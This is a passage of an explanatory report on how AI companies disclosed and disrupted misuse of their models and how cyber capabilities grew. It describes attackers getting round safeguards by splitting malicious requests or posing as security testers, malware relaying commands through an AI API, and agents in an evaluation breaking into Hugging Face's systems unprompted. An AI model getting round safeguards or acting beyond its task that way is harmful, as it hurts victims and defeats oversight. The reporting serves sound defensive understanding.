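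Operators can also move to another company's models. OpenAI disrupted an operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and later linked the people behind it to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. Many campaigns also depend little on chatbots. The Burke Institute accounts used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts. The institute's website consisted largely of other people's work, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copies. Closing the ChatGPT accounts could not remove the website or the related Telegram channels, which typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

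OpenAI probably gains more from investigating accounts than from banning them. Because people who use ChatGPT for office work give it their documents, investigators have read internal performance reviews, pay scales, and daily reports in which scammers listed the sum they hoped to extract from each victim. In the job-application case, OpenAI wrote that the fraudsters' use of AI at every step had "increased their exposure", and it could then tell other companies what to look for. The Cambodian scam investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later passed further signals to industry partners and the authorities.

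However, banning accounts can limit what OpenAI learns about misuse. OpenAI found out that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead only when the user, who still had an account after the refusal, came back to it. An immediate ban would have denied the user some editing help, but OpenAI would have known much less about the campaign.

### Did February 2024 change what other companies do?

The February 2024 disclosure had some direct influence on OpenAI's own practice, since OpenAI's October 2025 report still linked its technique labels to Microsoft's post from that month. Influence on other companies is harder to establish. In January 2025, Google reported on misuse of its Gemini models and found state-backed users from more than 20 countries. Anthropic followed that spring with a report on Claude, which included the operation that OpenAI connected to A2Z. The timing alone does not show that Microsoft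 and OpenAI prompted these reports. Google had reported on state hackers for years, and any company with a popular model would have found misuse once it looked. The A2Z case does show that the companies now help one another, since OpenAI credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" with making the connection possible.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement gives them a channel for the sort of notification Microsoft had promised a year earlier. But they might well have reached the agreement anyway, because Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had founded the Forum in 2023 partly to share information. The exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell how often a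 warning leads to a closed account.

In December 2024, Microsoft went further than closing accounts and sued a criminal network, Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. The network's members used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The lawsuit fits Microsoft's promise to act against misuse of its own services and resembles earlier lawsuits in which it used the courts to seize criminals' web domains.

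The SesameOp case follows the notification principle most closely. In July 2025 Microsoft's incident responders found SesameOp, a backdoor that gave attackers continuing access to a victim's computers, and Microsoft published the case in November. A backdoor normally contacts a server that the attackers control, which defenders can identify and block. SesameOp instead fetched encrypted commands from OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for software developers, and posted its results there. On the victim's network, this traffic could pass for ordinary use of an AI service. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled the API key and account that it believed the attackers had used. Apart from a few calls to the interface, the account had not used the models. The attackers used the service to relay messages, so a filter that checked prompts for harmful requests would not have detected them.

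### Disclosure remains voluntary

California and the European Union now require AI companies to report some serious incidents, but neither requires them to publish cases like the five from February 2024. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The definition covers catastrophic harm, dangerous loss of control over a model, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to injury or death. A spy's use of a model to write a phishing email falls far below this threshold. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

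The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 suggests how to comply and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. An attack that disrupted a power grid with a model's help might count as a serious incident, but Forest Blizzard's questions about radar would not. Here too, providers report to a regulator and have no general duty to inform the public.

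### Criticisms and replies

Companies choose which cases to publish. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five influence operations using its models had achieved little. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned against reading too much into this finding, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. OpenAI accepted part of this criticism in October 2024 when it described its report as a "snapshot". The later ratings support Goldstein's warning, because Dark Clark, an AI-assisted operation, did reach a real audience.

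Another critic quoted by GZERO Media found it "amusing" that OpenAI worried about misuse while rapidly developing the technology that made it possible. The company's interests are most visible in the June 2026 post. OpenAI needs data centres, and it reported that Chinese operators had been stirring up opposition to them, which could make local objections look like foreign propaganda. However, it also said that the operators were exploiting existing concerns and that it had found no sign of meaningful spread. OpenAI has also published unflattering findings, including a Category 5 rating and a refusal that failed to stop a campaign, which a company concerned only with its image would be unlikely to do. Its claim that people use ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times more often than to commit them is a better reason for suspicion, because only OpenAI has the data.

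Verification has improved since February 2024, but unevenly. After the May 2024 post, Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reported that OpenAI had not yet answered its question about what the company does to disrupt such actors. OpenAI's later reports include screenshots, web domains and the text of posts, so outsiders can check some of what happened beyond ChatGPT. In the Burke Institute case, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the think tank had falsely listed them as affiliates. Bogus Bylines is much harder to check. OpenAI counted nearly 100 articles under seven fake journalists' names in about a dozen outlets but, according to Antoniuk, did not identify the outlets. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI for the link between an account and a country. OpenAI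 sometimes acknowledges that it cannot confirm this link. In October 2025, it said that it could not independently attribute a group of Korean-language accounts to North Korea, though their behaviour was consistent with that attribution.

Better reporting cannot make up for the lack of monitoring on locally run models. OpenAI learned of the DeepSeek and Qwen systems in the "cyber special operations" only because someone used ChatGPT for the paperwork. A more careful official would have used the local model for that too. Security firms may still find the resulting malware or posts, but they will not have the prompts.

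The reports also show how much investigators can read. One person in the Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI has responded to concerns about ordinary users by saying that it looks for patterns of behaviour and does not judge isolated requests. This protects people from being banned over one odd question, but finding a pattern can mean reading far more of someone's conversations. In the scam case of July 2026, investigators read conversations that mentioned detention and escape attempts, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the people running the scams might themselves be victims of trafficking.

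## 2025 and 2026: whether AI still gives attackers only limited help

In October 2025, twenty months after the first disclosure, OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about cyberattacks as before. It wrote in a report that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working, and that it had found no evidence of new tactics or of "novel offensive capabilities" gained from its models. The report described three cyber cases.

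A Russian-speaking developer, apparently linked to criminal groups, used several ChatGPT accounts to work on malware for stealing passwords and controlling computers remotely. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Korean-language operators worked on malware and phishing emails, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs used in a related campaign. Chinese-language operators, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, wrote phishing emails in several languages and debugged their tools. They carefully adjusted the emails' tone but left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI thought its models had helped them make fewer language errors, write routine code faster and fix problems more quickly.

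In the Russian-speaking case, OpenAI asked whether the developer had gained anything not already available from "multiple publicly available resources". That test is hard to meet because instructions for most kinds of malware are public. A beginner who used a model to build in a week what would otherwise have taken a year would have gained nothing novel by this standard. OpenAI's statement could remain true even as its models became much more useful to attackers.

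### An espionage campaign run mostly by an agent

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a different way of using a model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic had detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

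The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked routine on their own, and passed them to several copies of the model. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to breaking in and deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

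Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That share does not measure how much AI improved the attacks. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools, which a state group could presumably have hired people to run. Its clearest gain was that a few operators could attack many organisations at once. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators lost time checking its results.

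Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but outsiders still could not verify the attribution or the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, includes indicators for several newer cases.

### Malware that calls a model

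On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that calls a language model while running. Conventional malware usually carries its own instructions, which helps defenders recognise further copies, but a program that gets code from a model can change what it does during an attack. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that Google considered this the first known use of such malware in a real attack.

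Google found two examples of AI-enabled malware, PromptSteal and PromptFlux. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by a member of Google's team, attributes PromptSteal to APT28, which used it in live operations. APT28 overlaps with Forest Blizzard, the Russian group that had asked OpenAI's models for help with basic file handling before February 2024. PromptFlux was experimental and tried to rewrite its own code using Google's Gemini model.

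Microsoft and OpenAI's 2024 claim that they had seen no particularly novel techniques no longer held for the industry as a whole. But Google's announcement did not establish that the new design worked better than the old one, and it is useful to an attacker only if it does. The next update, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), again described attackers' gains in late 2025 as productivity gains.

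### Microsoft's update of its 2024 findings

In *AI as tradecraft*, published on 6 March 2026, Microsoft now described attackers using AI at every stage of an attack, from researching targets to writing ransom notes. Most attackers still used it to produce text, code or media, and people still chose the objectives and targets and decided when to attack.

Its main examples were two North Korean groups. One of them, Jasper Sleet, places IT workers in remote jobs under false identities. It used AI to invent suitable names, pick out the skills listed in job advertisements, write CVs and insert workers' faces into stolen identity documents. The workers disguised their accents with voice-changing software during interviews. Once hired, they used AI to write to colleagues, answer technical questions and produce code.

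Almost none of this looks like hacking, and a test for novel offensive capabilities would probably miss it. But the help may matter a great deal, because a fraudulent employee has to do the job well enough to keep access to the company's systems. Microsoft said it had disrupted thousands of accounts connected to such workers, though it did not estimate how many of them would have failed without AI.

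Coral Sleet's work was closer to conventional hacking. The group used AI coding tools to write and revise malware, and AI agents to help create fake company websites, set up servers and test malicious code. It also got around a model's safeguards to create new malware. Microsoft found signs of AI assistance in the code, including green tick emojis marking successful requests.

Even so, Microsoft had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, which it attributed mainly to reliability problems and operational constraints. It called malware that queries a model while running "experimental and uneven". These judgements are compatible with the GTG-1002 case, since one capable group can adopt a method long before most others.

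### Mythos Preview and the first restricted release

The results of model tests soon became more alarming. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that it gave access only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It restricted access so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

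*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reported significant progress in multi-step simulated attacks. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster estimate. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

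In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a large improvement in developing exploits, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Project Glasswing had produced a surge in reported flaws, but its participants had also spent much more on looking for them. The evidence of improvement is stronger for exploit development, and OpenAI's testers had found in 2023 that GPT-4 was bad at it.

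Many security experts were less alarmed. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some thought the broader response was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to direct the models and check their findings. These users' accounts are useful evidence of how much the models can do alone. The absence of a wave of attacks is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview away from most potential attackers.

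Restricting one company's model can only delay attackers. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) discussed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He thought the agencies no longer believed that anyone could reserve powerful offensive capabilities for well-meaning users. One reason is open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

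### JadePuffer

In *JADEPUFFER*, published by the security firm Sysdig, Clark (2026) called a crude extortion attack in late June 2026 the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer but could not connect the operator to any state or known ransomware group.

An AI agent entered an exposed server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. Sysdig attributed the attack to a language model partly because the code contained explanations that people rarely write in throwaway scripts. The agent also corrected a failed login within 31 seconds, with a fix specific to the fault.

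In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said a person had still chosen the victim and set up the servers. The agent also used a database password that Sysdig had not seen it steal, so the operator may have obtained it earlier. Clark found none of the individual techniques new or sophisticated, but concluded that running ransomware now required little more than paying for an agent.

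Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quoted a more sceptical analyst, Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, who thought the operator looked like an amateur. Nobody had saved the encryption key, so the victim could not recover the records even by paying. The payment address appears as an example in Bitcoin documentation, and Sysdig could not tell whether the operator controlled it.

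Walton's criticism supports Clark's main point in one respect. If an amateur carried out the attack, the agent supplied technical skill the operator lacked, but not the judgement needed to collect a ransom. The case is evidence that AI makes destruction easier for unskilled attackers, but much weaker evidence that it makes extortion profitable for them.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's assessment of its own models changed in August 2026. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without step-by-step human help:

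- find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for developing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

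OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving prohibited cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant separate monitoring to catch some of the rest. It released Astra broadly in September but limited access to the model's most advanced cyber functions (OpenAI, 2026). In 2024 OpenAI had pointed to GPT-4's weakness as reassurance, but its case for releasing Astra safely depended on controlling what users could get from a very capable model.

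### Speed, scale, skill and new capability

The phrase "limited, incremental" covers several kinds of help that have developed differently. Anthropic's September 2026 report is the best source for comparing them because it includes both state groups and much weaker attackers. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they show what some attackers have achieved, not what is typical.

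There is strong evidence that AI increases the **speed** of both state groups and criminals. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group, consistent with the one Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they didn't. Defenders had previously relied on each new detection to slow attackers down and cost them money. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic had no measurements of the same people working without AI, but sequences such as JadePuffer's 31-second repair are hard to explain by human effort alone.

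Attacks have also grown in scale, though attempts are easier to count than harm. The Russian group targeted more than 20 organisations. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. State groups could already run large campaigns by assigning more staff, so AI probably just saves them labour. The same agents may make large campaigns possible for small criminal groups, which cannot easily hire dozens of specialists.

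Anthropic's broader account data suggest the same. Guru and colleagues scored the risk of 832 banned accounts and found that the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year ending March 2026. They acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Most activity was still preparatory, such as developing malware, and only 6.5% of the accounts used Claude to move between systems inside a victim's network.

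Lowering the skill needed for an attack matters mainly to weaker attackers, since state groups already have experts. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude, for free through stolen access keys, to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least four websites and separately took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. Guru and colleagues also found that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of their risk score, and concluded that the attackers who got the most help were not necessarily the most skilled.

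The cases in Anthropic's September report do not fully support CyberScoop's summary that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group in the report were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. Patience, secrecy and choosing useful targets also still matter to spies, and JadePuffer's operator failed at a much simpler task than long-term espionage.

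The October 2025 statement now holds up least well on **new capability**. The undergraduates' group ran agents around the clock to search for vulnerabilities. The group found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. A related effort found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in one month. The French-speaking activist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it successfully on real sites. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this.

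States have found and used previously unknown flaws for decades, but the capability appears to have been new to some of these attackers. For skilled state groups, the public evidence still mostly shows faster work and more automation. In July, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed company abuse reports in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* and concluded that attackers rarely used models for novel attacks. That is still a fair description of most reported misuse, but Anthropic's September cases are important exceptions.

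### Why tests and observed misuse can disagree

A capability test and a misuse report can reach different conclusions and both be right, because the test measures what a model can do under favourable conditions, while the report describes what particular people got out of it with safeguards in place.

Timing explains some of the difference. Parameter reported that OpenAI's models went from scoring 27% to 76% on a set of cybersecurity challenges in the three months to November 2025. OpenAI's reassuring October report came out during that period and covered accounts it had already investigated. Attackers also need time to build the software that turns a good model into a useful agent.

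How much AI helps attackers also depends on which models they can use. OpenAI's published Astra results on the newer exploit test came from a version with special access for defenders, not the ordinary product. In Anthropic's September 2026 cyber cases, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. It cited their safeguards, though restricted access and undetected misuse could also explain part of the result.

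Even attackers with access to a model may not need its most impressive abilities. They don't need an agent that can break into a protected browser if a company has left a database exposed, as JadePuffer's victim had. Tests can also make models look more useful to criminals than they are if they leave out practical work such as choosing a worthwhile victim or collecting a payment. Misuse reports can understate models' usefulness because they miss hidden use and the use of locally run models.

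At least one incident is a direct sign that test performance carries over to real systems. OpenAI acknowledged that, earlier in 2026, agents taking one of its cyber evaluations had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be solving test problems, and no attacker had asked them to break into the company's systems.
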